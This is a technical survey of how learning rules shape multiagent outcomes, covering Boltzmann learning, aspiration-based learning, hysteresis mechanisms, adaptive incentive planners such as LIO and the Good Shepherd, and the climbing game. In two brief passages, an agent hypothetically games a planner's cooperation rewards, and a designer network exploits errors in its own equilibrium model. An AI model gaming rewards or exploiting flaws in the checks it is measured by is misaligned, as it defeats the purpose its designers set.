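*Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) derives the same form from agents that add up past rewards and let the total fade at a fixed rate. The fading produces the entropy term, so with perfect memory only the replicator term remains. Two agents that use the same Boltzmann formula to turn their totals into choices will therefore end up always defecting if they never forget, but will keep cooperating some of the time if they do forget.

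Noisy rewards do not have the same effect as forgetting. In *The Emergence of Rational Behavior in the Presence of Stochastic Perturbations*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010) studied an exponential learning rule that leads to a replicator equation with random shocks. Dominated strategies eventually die out under this rule, however large the shocks. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is a dominated strategy.

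A Boltzmann learner is at rest when the bracket is zero for every action. This requires rᵢ − T ln πᵢ to be the same for all actions, or equivalently

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/T}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with each Q-value replaced by the action's true average reward. When it holds for all agents at once, they are in a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 for players who sometimes make mistakes. In this equilibrium, mistakes that lose more reward are less common.

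In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition for two identical agents is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+p)/T}}$$

At T = 1, we can solve the equation by repeated substitution. Starting from p = 0.5, the right-hand side gives 0.182, then 0.235, then 0.225, and soon 0.227. At this equilibrium both agents cooperate in about 5% of rounds, exactly one does in 35%, and neither does in 60%. Each earns 1.63 on average, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

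Either agent could earn more by always defecting, which would bring it 1.91 until the other agent adjusted. Each agent loses about 0.28 by cooperating but gains about 0.91 from the other's cooperation.

Someone who thinks that rewards decide the outcome could reply that the learning rule works by changing the rewards. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, show that the Boltzmann equation is exactly the replicator equation for a modified game, in which each agent also earns T times the entropy of its own choices. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices, and is 0 if it always does the same thing. Counting this bonus, an agent at the equilibrium gets about 2.16, and would get only 1.91 by always defecting. But the designer never assigned the bonus, and someone who looked only at the assigned rewards would predict mutual defection.

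### Learning with an aspiration level

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed their learning model in the 1950s. In the version that the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache applied to social dilemmas, each agent has an aspiration level A, and a reward counts as a success only if it is at least that high. The agent first converts its reward into a stimulus between −1 and 1:

$$s = \frac{r - A}{\text{largest gap between } A \text{ and any possible reward}}$$

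It then changes the probability π of the action it has just taken:

$$\pi \leftarrow \begin{cases}\pi + \alpha s(1-\pi) & \text{if } s \ge 0\\ \pi + \alpha s\,\pi & \text{if } s<0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the aspiration is 2. The largest gap is then 5 − 2 = 3. If both agents defect, each receives 1, so the stimulus is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. With α = 0.5 and a starting probability of 0.50, the probability of defecting falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.42, and the probability of cooperating rises to 0.58. A Cross learner with the same step size does the opposite:

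| First round | Cross: probability of cooperating next | Bush–Mosteller: probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Both defect | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Two Bush–Mosteller learners become more likely to cooperate after mutual defection, because both payoffs fall below their aspiration levels, and after mutual cooperation, because both payoffs exceed them. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, note that Cross learning is the special case in which every stimulus is positive, meaning that every payoff exceeds the aspiration level.

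Averaged over the four outcomes, the pushes towards and away from cooperation balance when each agent cooperates with probability 1/3. Agents at that point earn about 1.89 each. Slow learners can stay near it for a very long time, but they eventually leave. Macy and Flache found that simulated agents could by chance cooperate several times in a row and then lock into mutual cooperation. In some of their experiments, this happened in every simulation run.

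Izquierdo and colleagues replicated the model in a prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, which puts the balance point at 0.37. With a learning rate of 0.5, almost all of their 1,000 runs had reached near-certain mutual cooperation after 512 rounds. With a learning rate of 1/16, the runs were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. In theory, the slow learners will get there too, but it can take impractically long. Cooperation eventually takes over with probability 1 if the aspiration is below the reward for mutual cooperation and above the most an agent can guarantee itself, which here is the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

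The average movement is a poor guide near full cooperation. When both agents are very likely to cooperate, a round usually raises their probabilities of cooperating slightly. Occasionally one of them defects, and both probabilities fall sharply. These falls are large enough to make the average movement downward, but each round of mutual cooperation makes a fall less likely. If both agents start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5, there is a 44% chance that neither ever defects.

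This kind of cooperation is easily disturbed. Izquierdo and colleagues made the agents take the wrong action once in a thousand rounds. At a learning rate of 0.5, the agents occasionally left mutual cooperation and soon returned, but at 0.25 they usually needed many rounds to get back. The aspiration level matters even more. At an aspiration of 0.5, mutual defection also satisfies the agents, and pairs that started at 0.9 locked into cooperation about 70% of the time and defection about 30%. When the agents also made occasional mistakes, the simulations suggested that only mutual defection would last, because one mistaken defection can break up cooperation, but both agents must cooperate at once to leave mutual defection.

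The Bush–Mosteller rule therefore produces cooperation or defection depending on how the aspiration compares with the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward does not change the Boltzmann learners' equilibrium, which depends only on the differences between rewards. But for Bush–Mosteller learners whose aspiration stays at 2, it would make every outcome satisfactory, including mutual defection. Multiplying both the rewards and the aspiration by 10 does not change the Bush–Mosteller learners' behavior, but it makes the Boltzmann learners almost certain to defect.

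### Other simple rules

Roth–Erev learning is about as simple as Cross learning. In its basic form, the agent keeps a running total for each action, adds each reward to the total of the action that earned it, and chooses actions in proportion to their totals. If both totals are 5 and cooperating earns 3, the probability of cooperating rises from 0.50 to 8/13, or 0.62. If both totals are 60, the same reward raises it only to 0.51. This slowing with experience is called the power law of practice, which Ianni (2002) analyses mathematically in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*. Flache and Macy (2002) treat Roth–Erev and Bush–Mosteller learning as special cases of a more general model and find that both can produce what they call stochastic collusion, in which agents reach cooperation by chance and it then sustains itself.

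Some learning rules that seem different are the same rule with different parameter values. Pangallo, Sanders and Galla (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy*, use experience-weighted attraction. At the extremes of its parameters, it becomes reinforcement learning, a replicator equation with finite memory, or fictitious play, in which a player responds to how often the other has chosen each action so far. In such cases, asking which learning rule decides the outcome means asking which parameter does.

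The options an agent learns about also matter. Izquierdo and colleagues note that many people learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, although most of the reinforcement models used in experimental game theory predicted that they wouldn't. Erev and Roth traced the models' failure to the assumption that people learn only about single moves. Their improved model lets people also learn about strategies for the repeated game, such as tit-for-tat. Players can then learn more than one stable outcome. For players who can respond to the previous round, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four types of symmetric equilibrium, including always cooperating, always defecting and taking turns.

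### Two-action games

*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) analyzes the smooth Boltzmann equation for every game with two agents and two actions. It first shows that for any T above 0, the agents always settle down. If many pairs of learners start from slightly different probabilities and each pair is plotted as a point, the entropy term makes the area these points cover shrink at a constant rate, on a suitable scale. Learners therefore can't go round a closed loop forever, because the area inside the loop would have to stay the same.

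In matching pennies, the learning rule determines whether the players reach equilibrium. One player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they don't. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Under the replicator equation, the players circle around that equilibrium without ever reaching it. Under the Boltzmann equation, with the same rewards, they reach it at any positive temperature.

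The second result is that when both agents have the same T, a game with one Nash equilibrium has one rest point, which the agents reach from any starting probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so Boltzmann learners at T = 1 end up at 0.227 however cooperative they were at first. Kianercy and Galstyan contrast this with earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma, which found that the behaviour of ε-greedy learners never settled from some starting conditions.

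Games with two pure Nash equilibria and a mixed one between them, such as the stag hunt, can have three rest points when T is low. The middle one is unstable. In the stag hunt with rewards of 4, 0, 3 and 2, the probabilities of hunting stag at the three rest points are about 0.98, 0.77 and almost 0 when T = 0.25. Two agents that both start above 0.77 end up hunting stag nearly all the time and earn about 3.9 each. If both start below it, they end up hunting hare and earn 2 each. The outcome therefore depends on the starting point as well as on the rewards and the rule. Raising T can suddenly remove an equilibrium, and at T = 0.5 only the hare-hunting rest point is left.

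If the two agents have different temperatures, even some games with a single Nash equilibrium can have three rest points. The extra rest points exist only over a limited range of temperatures and correspond to no Nash equilibrium, so studying the rewards alone would not reveal them.

With three actions, learners may never settle. Sato and Crutchfield simulated rock-paper-scissors between agents whose memories faded slowly, and varied the reward for a tie. When a tie was worth 0.5 to one agent and 0.025 to the other, the agents' behaviour cycled regularly. When the second agent lost 0.365 instead, their behaviour became chaotic. The learning rule was the same in both cases, so the difference is also evidence that the rewards matter.

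### Regret and convergence

Leonardos and Piliouras proved two results about smooth Boltzmann learners that hold for any number of agents and actions. The first applies to every game and limits an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned from the best fixed choice in hindsight. Total regret never exceeds a constant, so average regret per round approaches zero. If the agent starts by choosing at random, the constant is proportional to the logarithm of the number of actions.

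The proof tracks how much probability the agent gives to the choice that turns out best. Let π\* be the best fixed mix of actions in hindsight. Under the learning equation, the quantity

$$\sum_i \pi^*_i \ln \pi_i(t)$$

rises at least as fast as regret builds up. It can never go above 0, because no probability is greater than 1. Total regret therefore can't exceed the distance from 0 at which the quantity started.

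This guarantee counts the entropy bonus as part of the reward. In ordinary rewards, which exclude the bonus, each Boltzmann learner in the prisoner's dilemma earns about 0.28 less per round than it would by always defecting, so its total regret grows without limit. If the guarantee held for ordinary rewards in this game, the agents would have to defect in nearly every round, because cooperating lowers an agent's reward by at least 1 each time.

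The second result is about weighted potential games. In such a game there is a single function, the potential, that goes up whenever an agent changes its action in a way that raises its own reward. The size of the rise is proportional to the agent's gain, with a fixed proportion for each agent. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that Boltzmann learners in these games converge to the set of quantal response equilibria, even if they all have different temperatures. As they learn, they keep raising the sum

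$$\text{expected potential} + \sum_k T_k \times \text{entropy of agent } k\text{'s choices}$$

until they come to rest.

Convergence does not guarantee a good result for the group. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game whose potential is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. Social welfare in those cases is 6, 5 and 2, so welfare falls as the potential rises.

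Difference rewards avoid this conflict because they make the group's utility, G, the potential. But the agents still raise G plus the entropy terms, which explains why the small bar did so badly at T = 1. Its G can't exceed 1.10, whereas the total entropy of ten guests who each toss a coin is about 6.9, so learning mostly made the guests more random.

### What the smooth equations assume

All these equations replace individual rounds with averages. Sato and Crutchfield assume that agents interact many times between changes in their action probabilities, so each learns the average reward of every action while the others' behaviour stays almost fixed. They also assume that agents choose independently and that the rewards for each combination of actions never change. Real learners may update after every round. If they do, a lucky first round can move a pair towards cooperation even though both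 agents would move away from it under the equation.

Barfuss (2021), in *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, says the averages can be justified either by making the learning rate very small or by having agents collect rewards over a large batch of rounds before each update. Barfuss built a learning algorithm that uses batches, and its behaviour came closer to the equations as the batches grew. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated Q-learners that chose from a continuous range of actions and found that lower temperatures required smaller learning rates to match the theory.

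The Boltzmann equation also assumes that the agent updates all its Q-values equally fast. Ordinary Q-learning updates the estimates for rare actions less often, so learners can depart from the predicted path even when their steps are small. Bloembergen and colleagues describe a variant, frequency-adjusted Q-learning, that divides each update by the probability of the action. An action that the agent takes a tenth of the time then gets updates ten times as large, to compensate for being updated less often.

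## The case for designing rewards around the learning rule

In the stag hunt, a designer can tell from the rewards only that hunting stag and hunting hare are both stable outcomes. A designer who also knows how the agents learn can calculate what would move them from one outcome to the other, and whether they would stay there afterwards.

David Wolpert, who along with Tumer had argued for taking the learning algorithm as given, was also among the first to study this. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2012) showed that gradually taxing a game's players and then gradually removing the taxes can leave them at a better equilibrium than the one they started from. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta later worked out when this succeeds for Boltzmann learners in two-agent, two-action games.

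### Bifurcation and hysteresis

In their main example, the agents earn nothing unless they choose the same action:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Welfare is 12 if both agents choose A and 9 if both choose B, but the column agent prefers B.

Let x be the probability that the row agent chooses A, and y the probability that the column agent does. The row agent earns 10y on average from A and 5(1 − y) from B, so A is better for it by 15y − 5. For the column agent, A is better by 2x − 4(1 − x), or 6x − 4. At a rest point, each agent's choice is the Boltzmann response to the other's:

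$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(15y-5)/T_{\text{row}}}}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(6x-4)/T_{\text{col}}}}$$

With the column agent's temperature fixed at 2, these equations have the following solutions for x:

| Row agent's temperature | Stable point near B | Unstable point | Stable point on the A side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.997 |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| 5 | None | None | 0.57 |

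As the row agent's temperature rises, the stable point near B and the unstable point approach each other. They meet at x = 0.26 when the temperature reaches about 1.51, and then both vanish. This kind of merger is called a saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is an abrupt change in the number or stability of a system's rest points as a parameter changes smoothly.

Suppose the pair has settled near B, with x = 0.05 and y = 0.14. The designer raises the row agent's temperature to 5. This removes the old rest point, so the pair moves to the only one left, at x = 0.57 and y = 0.43. The designer then slowly lowers the temperature to 1. The rest point near B reappears, but the pair is now on the other side of the unstable point and moves towards A, ending at x = 0.997 and y = 0.73. The agents behave differently from before even though the temperature is back at its old value. This dependence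 on the past is called hysteresis.

Welfare falls from 7.5 to 5.1 while the temperature is at 5, because the agents often fail to match. It ends at 8.7, well below 12, because the column agent, at a temperature of 2, still chooses B 27% of the time. If the designer then lowers both temperatures towards 0, starting with the row agent's, welfare approaches 12.

The column agent's temperature, T, also determines whether the pair moves to A or returns to B. When the row agent chooses almost at random, the column agent earns about 1 from A and 2 from B, so it chooses A with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/T)). The row agent prefers A if that probability is above 1/3, which requires T to be above 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. At T = 2 the probability is 0.38 and the pair moves to A, but at T = 1 it is 0.27 and the same intervention would return the pair to B.

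Yang, Piliouras and Basanta call this a hysteresis mechanism and point out that it requires little of the designer, who intervenes only temporarily. They prove that it can reach the best outcome in games of this kind, where both matching outcomes are equilibria and one of them has the highest welfare. The exception is when each agent would lose at least as much by deviating alone from the worse outcome as from the better one.

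The stag hunt falls under this exception. A hunter who switches alone loses 2 if both were hunting hare, but only 1 if both were hunting stag. A temporary rise in temperature can therefore move a pair from stag to hare, but never from hare to stag. The mechanism also can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has only one equilibrium.

### Taxes as temperature

A designer usually can't reach inside an agent and change its temperature. But as the bar example showed, multiplying a Boltzmann learner's rewards has the same effect as lowering its temperature, and a flat tax does the reverse. If an agent with temperature T₀ keeps a share 1 − τ of every reward, its Boltzmann weights become

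$$e^{(1-\tau)\,r/T_0} = e^{\,r/T}, \qquad T = \frac{T_0}{1-\tau}$$

A 50% tax doubles the temperature and an 80% tax multiplies it by five. If both agents in the example have an untaxed temperature of 1, the column agent pays 50% throughout, while the row agent's tax rises from 0 to 80% and then falls back to 0. Any rate above about 34% would push the row agent past the bifurcation.

Other learners respond to a tax differently. Once an ε-greedy learner's estimates have adjusted, a flat tax doesn't change its behaviour, because the order of its Q-values stays the same. For the Bush–Mosteller learners with an aspiration of 2, a 50% tax in the prisoner's dilemma would cut the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 1.5, which they would treat as a failure because it is below their aspiration. A designer who assumed the wrong learning rule could therefore tax agents that were cooperating and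 cause them to stop.

The mechanism also leaves some agents worse off. In the example, the row agent's average reward before tax rises from 4.2 to 7.3, while the column agent's falls from 3.3 to 1.5. The column agent could defeat the plan by evading its tax. Its temperature would then be 1, below the threshold of 1.44, and the pair would return to B, which the column agent prefers.

In some games, Wolpert and colleagues found paths on which every small change in the tax rates raises both players' expected rewards. On other paths, one player loses at first and gains later. That player might demand compensation, which they suggest funding with a bond that both players repay at the end. They also compared three ways of choosing each change in the rates. Letting each player set its own rate always did worst. A regulator maximising the sum of rewards did best when later rewards counted heavily,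 and bargaining between the players did best otherwise.

If a system operates close to a bifurcation, a small disturbance can also tip the players into a worse equilibrium, and because of hysteresis, restoring the old conditions will not necessarily bring them back. Wolpert and colleagues therefore suggest that a society might do well to stay away from bifurcations, even if that somewhat lowers welfare. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (2025) reports a similar hysteresis loop when the cost of vaccination rises and falls in a simulated population of Q-learners. The loop appeared only at low temperatures, and the results favour intervening early in a vaccination campaign.

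### Doing better than any Nash equilibrium

The second mechanism of Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, which they call optimal control, keeps agents exploring on purpose. It applies when both matching outcomes are equilibria but a mismatch has the highest welfare, as in this version of one of their games:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1, 1.1 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1.05, 0.05 |

Welfare is 1.2 when both agents choose A and 1.1 when both choose B. It would be 2 if the row agent chose A and the column agent chose B, but either agent could then gain a little by switching.

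If the designer makes the column agent's temperature very high and keeps the row agent's close to 0, the column agent chooses almost at random. The row agent then earns 0.55 on average from A and 0.525 from B, so it stays with A. The pair reaches the best outcome about half the time, and welfare averages about 1.6, more than in either pure equilibrium.

Yang, Piliouras and Basanta prove that in every game of this kind, some stable state of Boltzmann learners has higher welfare than any Nash equilibrium, and that a designer can steer the agents there from the best Nash equilibrium. The order of the steps can matter, because raising the wrong temperature first may move the agents towards the other equilibrium.

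Unlike the hysteresis mechanism, this one has to stay in place. It may also need fine control, since the row agent's two actions here differ in value by only 0.025 and the agent's temperature must be well below that. The column agent again has a reason to object, because it earns 1.05 instead of the 1.1 it would get if both chose A.

### A planner that looks one step ahead

With two agents and two actions, a designer can solve the equations. In larger problems, the designer may have to learn which rewards work. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this because a bonus changes the agents' behaviour only after they have learned from it.

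Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, dealt with this by giving a planner a model of the agents' next update. In the inner loop, each agent adjusts a parameter θ, which sets its probability of cooperating, in the direction that raises its own reward plus whatever the planner adds. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts its payments to raise the welfare V that it predicts after that update:

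$$V(\theta_1+\Delta\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2) \approx V(\theta_1,\theta_2) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the planner's payments, but the steps Δθ do, so the planner can follow the gradient through them.

Their prisoner's dilemma has rewards of 3, 0, 4 and 1, so defecting is always better by exactly 1. Imagine a simplified planner that pays a bonus b for cooperating. An agent that cooperates with probability p and has a step size η then moves by

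$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,p(1-p)(b-1)$$

Raising one agent's p raises welfare at a rate of 2, so this step changes predicted welfare by 2η[p(1 − p)]²(b − 1). This change grows with b, so the planner increases the bonus. Once b exceeds 1, the agents start to cooperate more.

The planner should also start early, because under this formula its gradient is about 360 times as large at p = 0.25, where the experiments began, as at p = 0.01. If the agents have already settled into defection, the planner gets almost no signal about which payments would help.

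The full planner was a small neural network that could reward or punish each agent by up to 3, depending on what both had done. Baumann and colleagues tested it in three games, including chicken, in which an agent does best by defecting against a cooperator but worst when both defect. These are the average probabilities of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

| Game | No planner | After 4,000 episodes with the planner | After 4,000 more without it |
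|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the stag hunt, the planner got the agents to cooperate by temporarily rewarding cooperation, which a temporary change in temperature can't target specifically. The agents kept cooperating after the extra rewards ended because mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original game. It isn't an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation collapsed once the extra rewards ended.

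However, a planner can intervene permanently without continuing to hand out large rewards. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. Agents rarely incurred the punishment, so the total rewards and punishments it handed out per round fell towards zero.

The planner could instead have paid each agent the other's reward, which would give both the same interests. Learning the payments is useful when they are costly or limited. When the planner could only move rewards from one agent to the other, mutual cooperation reached 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 98.9% in chicken. In the stag hunt it averaged 69.2% and varied greatly between runs.

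These results depended on the planner having exact formulas for how the agents' parameters affected their rewards. When it had to estimate these effects from play, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3%, and the average reward it added per round rose from 0.77 to 3.31. When the planner can't see the agents' parameters, Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring them from the agents' actions, but they note that agents in adversarial settings may have an incentive to hide how they work.

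### Agents that learn to pay each other

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, a method that uses no central planner. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that determines how much reward the agent gives the others for their actions.

In the inner loop, the agents act, receive payments and update their policies. They then act again with the updated policies. In the outer loop, each agent adjusts its incentive function according to how much reward it got from the environment in this second round, minus a cost for the payments it made. If ηᵢ stands for the parameters of agent *i*'s incentive function, θ̂ⱼ for agent *j*'s updated policy and Jᵢ for agent *i*'s reward from the environment, the gradient is

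$$\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \eta_i} = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta_j}{\partial \eta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial \hat\theta_j}$$

The first factor measures how a different payment would have changed agent *j*'s update, and the second measures how that change would have affected agent *i*. Baumann's planner predicts the effect of an update before it happens, whereas LIO measures it afterwards.

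In the Escape Room game used to test LIO, one agent can earn 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1. The highest possible total reward is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three if two of them must pull. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to both totals, while ordinary policy-gradient learners ended with negative totals. Adding an action that let those learners give reward to another agent helped only in some runs, because the benefit of giving appears in later episodes and the learners optimised one episode at a time.

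In Cleanup, a larger game in which apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, one LIO agent cleaned while the other picked apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a central learner trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

LIO doesn't guarantee a good result for the group, since each agent pursues its own reward. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for a joint reward close to −2. When one LIO agent faced an ordinary learner, it rewarded the other for cooperating while it defected, and the joint reward was about −3. Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that agents could misuse incentives to exploit others, and that recipients in their method can't refuse an incentive.

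A central designer can use the same gradient to raise the whole group's welfare. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this and needs one new batch of experience per update instead of two, because it uses each batch to evaluate the previous incentives and to train the agents again.

### The Good Shepherd

A designer that looks only one update ahead can miss effects that take longer to appear. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trains the designer, which it calls a mechanism, on the participants' whole learning process. In the inner loop, participants learn against a fixed mechanism, for 50 steps in the simplest games. In the outer loop, the mechanism changes its policy to increase its total return over all those steps, then the process repeats with new participants.

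If the mechanism has access to the participants' internals, it can compute gradients through all their updates. Otherwise it uses evolution strategies, trying many slightly altered versions of its policy and moving towards those that did well. This requires no knowledge of the learning rule, but it takes a lot of training. With 256 altered versions, 50 learning steps and 10,000 outer updates, the participants took 128 million learning steps, for which a designer would normally need a simulator.

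Balaguer and colleagues tested the mechanism as a player in 12 games with two agents and two actions, where it maximised its own return. It matched the best rival strategy in 11 games and clearly beat every rival strategy in the prisoner's dilemma.

In another test, the mechanism was trained to maximize the participants' average reward. Four participants each decided how much of their money to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6, and the mechanism divided the proceeds. Under equal division, participants get back only 0.4 of each unit they contribute, so each earns the most by contributing nothing. Simulated learners reached higher welfare under the trained mechanism than under four fixed rules, including equal division.

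One of those fixed rules divided the pool in proportion to the amounts contributed. Each unit returned 1.6 to its contributor, so contributing everything was best for each participant and for the group. Participants who had finished learning couldn't do better under any other rule. The trained mechanism's advantage in the simulations must therefore have come from getting learners to full contribution faster, within the ten steps they had. A designer who compared only the final equilibria would have missed that advantage.

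Balaguer and colleagues also tried the mechanism on 236 groups of people, and it again did better than the fixed rules. But they had to discard 39% of the responses because these were random actions, used to fill in for participants who had dropped out. The remaining members of those groups were still playing partly against these random actions. It is encouraging that a mechanism trained on simulated learners worked for people at all, but the game was simple and lasted ten rounds.

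*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, argues that designers may need to model how people actually behave, because people depart from rational choice in ways that standard economic theory leaves out. It also warns that using opaque algorithms to shape human interactions can have harmful side effects.

### When the designer's model is wrong

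Some recent methods skip the learning process and predict its outcome. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) first trained a neural network to predict the equilibrium of any two-player game with up to 16 actions per player. They then trained a second network to propose changes to the rewards, using gradients passed back through the first. Once trained, the second network can propose rewards for a new game almost immediately.

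The equilibria are correlated equilibria and a looser variant, coarse correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring the recommendation. The method assumes that the agents will settle on the particular equilibrium that the first network predicts.

The experiments show how a designer can exploit errors in its own model. In one task, an employer couldn't observe the agents' effort, so it offered payments that depended on the result of their work. Under the predicted correlated equilibria, the payments raised the employer's average profit by 0.25. When an exact solver computed the equilibria, the gain was only 0.05, and the share of cases in which the payments did no harm fell from 79% to 52%. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the second network had learned to exploit the first one's errors. With coarse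 correlated equilibria, the gain fell less, from 0.33 to 0.20.

A model can describe agents' interests correctly and still omit how they choose. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider a leader who pays several independent followers, and prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small adjustment improves the result. They assume that the leader knows each follower's decision problem and that followers break ties in the leader's favour. Suppose a follower earns 5 from one job and 4 from the job the leader wants done. A payment of 1 makes the two equal, and under the tie-breaking assumption the follower chooses the leader's job. A Boltzmann learner would choose it only half the time, whatever its temperature.

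Other recent work lets the designer learn about the agents while influencing them. The designer in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) alternates between setting payments to test the agents' preferences and setting them based on what it has learned. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) applies a similar approach to settings where current actions change later conditions. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), the planner infers hidden traits such as skill from the agents' behaviour. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, let the learning rule itself be unknown, provided it belongs to a known set of candidates.

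A designer that keeps experimenting also keeps changing the problem the agents are trying to solve. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets taxes for simulated workers, also run by language models, who adjust how much they work. The planner reached 84.9% of the welfare benchmark when its prompt included instructions both to explore new tax schedules and to settle on a good one. Welfare fell by 7.0 points without the instruction to explore and by 21.9 points without the instruction to settle.

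Some interventions work only because the agents learn imperfectly. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) tries to reduce congestion among Q-learning drivers by giving them recommendations, without changing their rewards. It uses Q-learners because no-regret learners in the same game would converge to the Nash equilibrium. If the drivers switched to a better learning rule, the designer could lose influence over them.

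Agents might also learn to anticipate the designer. The learners in the Baumann and LIO experiments moved towards whatever currently earned more reward and did not account for how their behaviour would affect later incentives. A more far-sighted agent might learn that a planner rewards cooperation only while it is rare, and defect often enough to keep receiving those rewards.

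## Whether a shared reward is enough

Many of the difficulties described so far arose because the agents had different interests. If every agent receives the same reward, none can gain at another's expense, and the best joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium. This is the most favourable case for reward design. If rewards alone determine what agents learn to do, any sensible learning rule should reach that best outcome.

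### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tried ordinary Q-learning in this setting. In their climbing game, two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both to choose a, but Q-learners rarely get there. At first each agent chooses almost at random, so the row agent's average rewards are

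$$a:\ \frac{11-30+0}{3}\approx-6.3,\qquad b:\ \frac{-30+7+6}{3}\approx-5.7,\qquad c:\ \frac{0+0+5}{3}\approx1.7$$

The column agent's averages are −6.3 for a, −7.7 for b and 3.7 for c. Action c has the highest average for both agents, so they begin by choosing c together and earning 5. The row agent then discovers that b earns 6 against c, and switches. The column agent can now earn 7 by choosing b, so it switches too. They keep choosing b because an agent that tries a alone gets −30.

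Action a would be the row agent's best choice only if the column agent chose it more than about 61% of the time, assuming the column agent split its other choices equally between b and c. But the column agent is also choosing a less often, for the same reason.

Claus and Boutilier argue that Q-learners with a shared reward will almost certainly reach some equilibrium if their learning rates shrink suitably and they explore less over time without ever stopping. Leaving an equilibrium generally takes several exploratory moves close together, and such clusters become rarer as exploration fades. The agents therefore settle down, but they can stay stuck at one equilibrium even when another has a higher reward. The policy-gradient algorithm in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* likewise guarantees only a local optimum, which small changes in the agents' policies can't improve.

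### Relative overgeneralization and miscoordination

In the climbing game, agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better with an arbitrary partner. Wei and Luke (2016) call this relative overgeneralization in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*.

Wei and Luke note that this requires at least three actions per agent. To see why two aren't enough, let the shared reward be w if both choose a, z if both choose b, x if only the column agent chooses b, and y if only the row agent does. With a partner equally likely to choose either action, the row agent prefers b if y + z > w + x, and the column agent prefers b if x + z > w + y. Adding the two inequalities gives z > w, so both agents can favour b only if both choosing b is better than both choosing a. The stag hunt draws learners to the worse equilibrium with only two actions, but its rewards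 aren't shared.

Miscoordination is a different problem, in which agents fail to agree on one of several equally good equilibria. Suppose two agents choose between two actions, and both get 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Even though they share a reward, they could keep choosing different actions. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, small random differences soon led Q-learners to choose the same action, and they settled on each of the two about half the time.

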